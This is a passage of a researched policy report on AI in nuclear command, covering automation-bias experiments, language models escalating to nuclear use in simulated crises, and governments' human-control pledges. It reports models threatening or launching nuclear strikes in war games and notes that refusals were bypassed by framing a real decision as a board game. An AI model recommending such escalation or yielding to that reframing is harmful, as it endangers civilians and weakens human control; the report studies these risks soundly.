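Only one of these experiments put people in a situation like Petrov's. For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave 113 people five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and decided whether to strike first. In the first four crises, they then learned what North Korea had done.

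One group had no AI system. A second had a system that was reliable in the first four crises, and a third had a system that made an obvious mistake in one of those four. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Approximate number of people |
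|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI system that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI system that had made an obvious mistake | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages and the total. The difference between the groups is large, but it comes from about eight extra launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no lives were at stake. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show whether people trusted the machine because it was a machine or would have followed any adviser with a good record.

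However, the pattern fits other research. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for nuclear warning, because a good system might be right for years before its first serious mistake, and Tao's participants learned to trust their system after only four crises.

### Who is more likely to check?

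Studies outside the military help explain why the results differ. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a review in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

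Experts seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks quickly.

Nuclear warning crews are experts with strong reasons to be careful, so they should be better than most experimental subjects at catching a false warning. But they have very little time, and few of them have seen a convincing alarm. The president has even less practice and, in Blair's timetable, seven minutes to deliberate. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* argues that staff could hardly check the machine's result in the time available and would have to believe it. That claim is too strong, since in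 1980 NORAD needed only about three minutes to report that its sensors had detected nothing. It seems more accurate for an opaque system that has already merged the sensor data.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

Fatal accidents show that people can trust machines too much or too little. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures: the automatic tracking failed, the equipment meant to recognise friendly aircraft failed, and crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that human operators were in the loop.

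In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, who trusted a machine that was wrong. It might have made no difference on the Vincennes, or done harm, because that crew overruled a machine that was right. In both cases, the crews needed a quick way to find out which source was wrong.

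### Is human disobedience the safeguard?

Orlando argues in the journal Survival that human fallibility has helped to keep the peace. According to RTVI's summary of his article, people have repeatedly prevented disaster by using common sense instead of following instructions. Doubt, fear and caution make them pause, and a machine has none of these. Orlando also thinks that AI copes badly with new situations and can't explain its reasoning. He would accept AI in intelligence analysis but not in launch decisions.

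Under Soviet procedure, Petrov was supposed to rely on the computer, and he believed that most of his colleagues would have done so. According to Brookings, another officer might have interpreted a warning of five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership.

The other cases support him less. In 1979 and 1980 people mostly followed their procedures and checked the sensors. The trouble in 1980 was partly that they kept following their checklists after they knew the warning was false. Some disobedience would have helped, but so would better procedures. A safeguard that depends on the right officer being on duty is a weak one. The Vincennes case also shows that people under stress may depart from a machine's output and be wrong.

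Others expect better sensing to do more good than human instinct. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, writes that AI could assess far more data than an analyst, without anger or fear. Messmer thinks any extra time this gave leaders could greatly reduce the risk of escalation, provided the system doesn't produce false alarms of its own.

Suppose AI made false alarms ten times rarer, so that they came once every 30 years instead of once every three. The risk of a mistaken launch would fall unless people also became at least ten times as likely to act on each false alarm. In Tao's experiment, a trusted AI system made people about 3.6 times as likely to launch. If real leaders responded the same way, the better system would still cut mistaken launches by almost two-thirds, on this rough calculation.

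This favours better sensing, but the tenfold improvement is an assumption. Rautenbach warns that software trained largely on simulated attacks might fail in real conditions. Designers must also choose between missing attacks and giving false alarms. Imbrie and Buchanan report an argument that Chinese planners worry more about missing an attack, because their forces are smaller and slower than America's. A government with that fear might use AI to make its warning system more sensitive, and so get more false alarms.

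The two positions are partly compatible, because AI could reduce the number of false alarms while officers keep direct access to the sensor data and the authority to reject the AI system's conclusion. Rautenbach also recommends giving leaders more time, for example by moving away from launch on warning. Extra time would help whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

### Practising on false warnings

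The most encouraging result in Tao's experiment is that one obvious failure was enough to make people check the evidence again. Warning crews could therefore train with systems that sometimes fail. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar exercise for military operators, in which supervisors would deliberately put errors into an AI system's output and see whether operators found them by comparing the output with other data. Operators who missed obvious errors might be relying on the system too much.

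Such drills would also give a better measure of how often people catch false warnings than a handful of Cold War alarms can. They would have to include presidents and their advisers, who make the decision and have the least practice. They would need equipment completely separate from the live warning system, because the 1979 alarm began with a simulated attack that reached the real displays.

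## What do language models do with nuclear weapons in simulated crises?

In simulated crises, language models that play or advise the leaders of nuclear-armed states often threaten to use nuclear weapons and sometimes use them. The same model can launch in nearly every run of one experiment and almost never in another, depending on the rules and wording. As far as outsiders know, no state plans to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the results matter mainly for the advice a model might give to the people who decide.

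### From prompt to score

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with models that are now old. A brief on the study from HAI, a Stanford University institute, describes eight "nation agents" run by one of five models, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Over 14 simulated days, the agents responded to one another by choosing from a list of 27 actions, and the researchers scored how far they escalated. Nuclear attacks were rare, but *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in the study escalated at first, with no predictable pattern.

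Later experiments mostly keep this design. A prompt describes the crisis, the model picks an action from a menu, and a program works out the result and puts it into the next prompt. Each action has a score, so researchers can compare models.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

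Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

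The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

Turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini went roughly like this:

1. **Prompt.** The scenario warned that the enemy wanted to overthrow the government, and the game would end at turn 20. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.
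2. **Forecast.** GPT-5.2 expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attacks. Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to mobilise its conventional forces.
3. **Decision.** GPT-5.2 announced and chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which scored 725. It described several small strikes on military targets only.
4. **Result.** An accident raised the action by three steps to 1,000, an all-out nuclear attack.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

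| Model | Action scoring 450 or more | Threat to cities or higher (850 or more) | All-out nuclear attack (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side took an action scoring 450 or more, which Payne reports as tactical nuclear use. There were three all-out attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents caused the other two, both by GPT-5.2.

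The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, not of decisions, but it has been described in confusing ways. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* applies it to threats of nuclear strikes, and Singer's essay in AI Frontiers describes models that "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The models made about 650 choices, and Payne counts 28 that scored 450 or more and were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, so between about 4 and 11 per cent of choices scored 450 or more.

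Some of these choices were only threats. The two actions just below an all-out attack, at 850 and 950, threaten enemy cities without firing at them. Payne notes that three times a model made such a threat without anyone having used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat below 95 per cent.

Even a high share of games with an action scoring 450 or more would mean little. Six of the 30 actions score that high, so a player choosing at random would pick one a fifth of the time, and would almost certainly pick at least one in a game of average length, which has about 31 choices.

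No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though a random player would choose one more than a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, and 45 times they returned their forces to the starting positions. Nuclear attacks and threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only four of the 28 that Payne could follow up.

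### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games with an action scoring 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Typical (median) highest score | 175 | 900 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned they could escalate safely. When it played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it attacked or threatened cities when it was about to lose. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one, but against other models it won all six games without a deadline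 and only two of six with a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be separated from that of the rest of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that defeat would destroy their government. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to work on each one. They made GPT-5.2 reason about the end of a game, but real wars don't end on a fixed turn with a winner decided by territory. Still, a real warning of nuclear attack comes with a deadline, and anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

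The annihilation scenario is the closest to a false alarm. It included a warning "with high confidence" that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, but the background material rated confidence in the intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. In one game, Claude pointed out these gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4, although its opponent had already been using nuclear weapons and issuing final warnings. Two games are far too few to show which model would handle a warning better.

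### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models much shorter tasks in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them.

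In each escalation scenario, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and added sentences to some versions, which gave 9,514 prompts across all four subjects. They put each prompt to each model five times, with the options reshuffled each time, and collected about 380,000 answers. The scenarios have no correct answer. The main score is the share of answers in which the model chose either nuclear option.

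That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice would give 40 per cent. Almost all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This looks very different from Payne's result, partly because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, a game with 31 choices would have about a 47 per cent chance of including it at least once. The benchmark also asks a single question, so no model has to react to an opponent's nuclear strike.

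Changing the state that the models advised had a large effect. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the states' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Some answers for China, for example, cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Wording had a smaller effect, and only on some models. One version added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

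The models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, so consistency doesn't make a model safe.

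The fixed menu left out some of what the models would have recommended. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a military fallback.

### One model, four results

In a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models, again including GPT-5.2, to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, so launching always won. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians.

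| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Action scoring 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for up to 12–20 turns | Action scoring 450 or more in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on one move with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

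These measures aren't directly comparable, but no single number can describe GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Touchent's main finding was that language can change how often a model launches nuclear weapons. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When it was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to write out its analysis in English and 37 per cent if told to write it in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences for Sonnet are too large to be chance.

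Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part once the prompt described the decision as a move in a board game. This is good evidence that models treat a game differently from a real question, so simulated crises may exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a strike in a real one. However, a military planner could also get around a refusal by describing a real decision as a game.

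### Training or rules?

Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

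League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the games instead. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the models write their own moves. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free-form moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

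The rules probably explain a large part of the escalation. Payne's game rewards the side that escalates further, and Touchent's makes launching the winning move. But the rules can't explain all of it, because models given identical prompts in the benchmark chose nuclear options at very different rates. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the type of move. This would be an inexpensive way to separate the effect of the rules from the model's own tendencies.

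More realistic scenarios have produced more restraint. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and their use was mostly limited. The wars most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay doesn't give the rates, so the results are hard to compare with Payne's.

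### People escalate in games too

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with human players, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action, and players know that nobody will die. A high rate of nuclear use by models does not by itself show that they are more dangerous than people. Showing that would require people and models to play the same game, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a human comparison group.

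The few direct comparisons between models and people have conflicting results. Jensen and colleagues cite an American-Chinese war game without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan that year in which an AI system playing the American National Security Council tried harder than the human council to avoid a confrontation. The human team playing China backed down when it faced the human council, but attacked islands held by Taiwan when it faced the AI system. Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, which suggests that a restrained adviser can be unsafe if an opponent sees the restraint as an opportunity.

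People now also play crisis games against models. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run adversary in a simulated Arctic crisis, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The organisers wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system could convincingly imitate a state. If officers trained regularly against models that never make concessions, they might come to expect real opponents to refuse them too.

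### From a model's advice to a leader's decision

Payne is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He doesn't expect a government to put a model in charge of nuclear weapons, and told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

A planning team might ask a model for ways to respond to a crisis and keep a nuclear threat it suggests on the list for completeness. A leader could then choose the threat without knowing that it came from a model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal. This seems more likely than a model persuading a president to launch, because threats are the nuclear option that models recommend most.

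Inconsistent answers make the problem worse. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, and ten analysts each ask it once, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An official who already wants a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one, and present that answer as independent support. Asking many times and reporting all the answers would reveal the inconsistency.

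Singer argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a model's advice against it. This is plausible, but advice can also matter when a leader is undecided or already wants what the model recommends. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides some experimental support for doubting that advice changes decisions. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to a chatbot, a person or nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did. Tao's participants, by contrast, launched far more often when an AI system they had learned to trust recommended it.

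Whether to donate depends mostly on a person's own values, while the chance of an attack is a factual question that an adviser might know more about. A leader may therefore resist a model's answer on whether a nuclear strike is justified but accept its estimate of what the enemy is about to do. Payne's models often predicted their opponents' moves well, but some of their errors were disastrous. GPT-5.2 held back for most of one game, and Gemini predicted that it would do so again on the turn when GPT-5.2 attacked.

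## What have governments promised about human control, and can it be checked?

At least five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said publicly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty binds them to these promises, and no state lets others inspect its nuclear command, control and communications systems to check whether it is keeping them. The promises rule out a machine that launches on its own, but most would still let a leader approve a machine's recommendation after two minutes' thought.

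### The promises in order

| Date | Who | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Statement of national policy |
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
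| December 2024 | US Congress, Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a law |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight is maintained" | Not binding |
| 19 October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Statement to a UN committee |
| 19 November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" | Understanding, as an American minister described it |
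| 4 December 2026 | 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty | A call for human control of all nuclear weapons | Doesn't bind the nuclear-armed states |

The 2022 promise is the broadest of the national ones because it also covers early warning. The three governments put it in a joint document for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024).

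Biden and Xi promised less when they met in Lima. Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could automate its entire warning system without breaking the promise.

Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's decision. This is a statement of policy, so it sets out what Congress wants from the Pentagon but doesn't ban any particular system.

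### A resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

Mexico led the work on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. It asks them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

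The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

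Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, had promised much the same thing in 2022. They said they couldn't support the resolution because it didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The resolution does mention AI's possible benefits for disarmament but not for nuclear command. That is not a strong reason to vote against it, though, since it doesn't ask anyone to keep AI out of NC3. Russia objected that the Assembly was taking up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. RSIS thinks these states wanted to avoid creating expectations about how they should behave, even in a non-binding text.

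At the same session, the United States explained its vote on a separate, broader resolution about military AI by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

Some governments that took the problem seriously also had doubts about the nuclear text. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but said that the text didn't address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. It also thought one passage might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt complained that Mexico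 had given up much of the original draft to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that those states had rejected it anyway.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative on 3 November, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). It is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a successor resolution.

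### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

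Bessent's wording, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is broader than the Lima statement but weaker. It covers all major military operations, which must include a nuclear strike, although he didn't mention nuclear weapons. But having humans "involved" is a weaker requirement than human "control". He also spoke of humans being involved in decisions "that SI makes", which taken literally means the machine decides. It would be unwise to read much into a phrase from a television interview, and a signed text might be worded more carefully.

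India's promise, reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), is close to the Lima wording. The parties to the ban treaty made the most recent appeal, at a conference in New York that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the parties listed early warning, which the Lima statement leaves out, among the systems where AI could raise the risk.

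### What counts as human control

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, reports an attack with high confidence and recommends a stored strike option. The president approves it two minutes later, the crews check the codes and turn their keys, and the warning turns out to be false.

This launch would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. It would also satisfy the quoted principle in Section 1638, because people carried out the launch, and the Shenzhen understanding, because people were involved. The 2022 promise is harder to satisfy, since the AI system was "informing" the president. But a government could say that an analyst had been watching the screen and that this counted as human involvement. None of the wordings specifies how much time the person must have or what evidence they must be able to see, even though people can approve a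 machine's advice without really checking it.

The promises also leave open which person must decide. In most accounts of Perimeter, a few officers in a bunker make the final decision, which would still count as human control.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have no shared definition of human control, so two governments could sign the same statement and commit to different things. Some may mean that a person has to approve each action, and others that a person supervises and can step in. States also haven't specified which actions must stay under human oversight. In China, "NC3" refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition covers everything from monitoring the situation to directing the forces.

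The definition of "AI" also affects what resolution 80/23 covers. RSIS uses the term only for systems that learn from data, which excludes fixed-rule automation. Under that definition, the resolution's request for policies against autonomous decisions wouldn't cover a fully automatic system built from fixed rules. Its more general demand for human control would, because that applies to all NC3.

### Why outsiders can't check

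Software is much harder for arms inspectors to check than missiles, which they can count. A visitor to a command center could watch two officers read a warning without learning whether a person or a model had written it. The hosts could also change the software after the visitor left. A thorough inspection would show a rival how to attack the system, so governments have a good reason to refuse one. The promise to stop aiming missiles at other countries had a similar weakness, since Russia and the United States could reportedly retarget their missiles within seconds.

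Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify the promises. This is a serious objection to relying on them, but they still have some value. A government has its own reasons to avoid a wrongful launch, which would probably bring retaliation. An officer or engineer can also cite a public rule when a colleague proposes to automate another step. And a country's own auditors can inspect systems that foreigners can't. In the United States, the GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general already examine parts of the nuclear forces and publish some of their findings. Russia and China offer outsiders nothing comparable, so domestic audits do more to reassure Americans about their own forces than to reassure anyone about Russia's or China's.

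The promises are probably most reliable for the launch decision itself, which few leaders want to give up, and less reliable for warning and intelligence, where AI is useful. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. It is unclear from the quotation whether any of that data is used for nuclear warning, but this use of AI would be compatible with the Lima promise either way.

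Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states should tell one another which features of AI systems they would find destabilising. This might stop a government from adding a harmless feature that its rivals were likely to misread, but it wouldn't prove what any state had installed.

### A ceiling on the yearly risk

Saltini and Pan think states should agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, instead of adopting a rule about human involvement. States would then set a measurable limit, such as a yearly chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000. "Accidental" here includes mistaken launches.

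The idea comes from nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety equipment for reactors. After a 1975 study estimated the chances of different accidents, and especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they moved towards setting required results and letting operators decide how to achieve them. They illustrate this approach with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the skydiver free to use a ripcord or an automatic device. In 1986 they set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

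The suggested limit for launches is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10 million per year for each state. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met it for a century, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 1 in 11,000. The limit would apply to fixed rules, machine learning and any later technology, and the two-minute approval would fail it if it made a wrongful launch too likely. The existing American limits on warhead accidents don't cover such a launch.

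### Testing for something that has never happened

No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, but this is weak evidence about whether any state meets the limit. If such launches happened at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. *T* years without such a launch are therefore good evidence only against rates higher than about 3/*T*.

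| Record without a wrongful launch | Highest yearly rate it leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| About 80 years, for the whole world | 1 in 27 |
| About 500 years, adding up each state's years with nuclear weapons | 1 in 170 per state |
| 30 million years | 1 in 10 million |

Even the 500-year record is 60,000 times too short. It also comes almost entirely from older equipment, and a new AI system starts with no record.

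Saltini and Pan would instead use an event tree, which splits the disaster into steps that people can study separately. They start with an AI system that invents threat data and ask whether backup systems correct it, whether operators check the source, and what happens if both fail. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Step | Chance | Tests without a failure needed to support it |
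|---|---|---|
| The system reports a convincing attack that isn't happening | 1 in 10 each year | 30 years of data |
| Backup systems don't correct it | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Operators check the source data and still miss it | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 10 | 30 |

The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in a million. That is ten times the limit, so the government would have to improve one of the steps or take the AI system out of that role. It would also have to draw a tree for every other possible starting event, such as a hacked sensor, and add up the risks.

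These tests are possible, since engineers could replay 30 years of recorded sensor data through the software in much less than 30 years, and 300 drills is a manageable number. But multiplying the figures works only if each one accounts for the failures that came before it. Suppose one false report in 100 fools both the backup systems and the operators, perhaps because the same model prepared the data for both. The yearly risk is then about 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

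To rule this out, testers would have to drill both safeguards together. To meet the limit, the pair could fail at most once in 100,000 false reports. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 drills without a failure, or more than 800 years at one drill a day.

The last step is harder still, because no drill can make a president believe that a real attack is coming. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human behaviour and organisational habits poorly. Reactor regulators kept some fixed rules and overlapping safeguards for similar reasons, and Saltini and Pan want nuclear command to do the same. They also admit that governments may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that promising human control is not enough.

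Reactor regulators also have some advantages. They can inspect the plants and compare their estimates with a long record of faults and accidents. A reactor's pipes fail by accident, whereas an enemy attacking a warning system would look for the sequence of failures that its designers overlooked.

A figure such as 1 in 10 million would therefore be more of an aspiration than a measurement, and an agency that wanted to install a system could choose assumptions that made it pass. The broader goal that AI must not increase the risk seems easier to test, because it doesn't require knowing the absolute risk. Drills and recorded data could show whether a drop in false reports outweighs any rise in the share of them that operators fail to catch. This comparison would not measure any change in how the president reacts to a warning that an AI system has endorsed.

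### Tests for the people and limits on the jobs

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard way to assess AI before it enters the nuclear forces, which is less ambitious than a numerical ceiling. The Pentagon and the agency responsible for warheads would write the standard, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessments. They would measure how often a model makes things up in conditions close to its real use, stage attacks on both the system and its operators to see how they respond, and test operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

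This would produce better evidence than a promise, because it measures the person and the machine together. But the memo doesn't say how bad a result would have to be to stop a project. It also leaves much of the judgement to agencies that may want the technology. An outside reviewer with access to the results would help with that.

Another approach limits AI by function. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who divided nuclear work into eight functions. They considered research relatively low-risk but thought decision support could be extremely dangerous. The resulting policy options would give AI no authority to launch and include using it first for jobs such as maintenance, searching for software flaws and sorting images.

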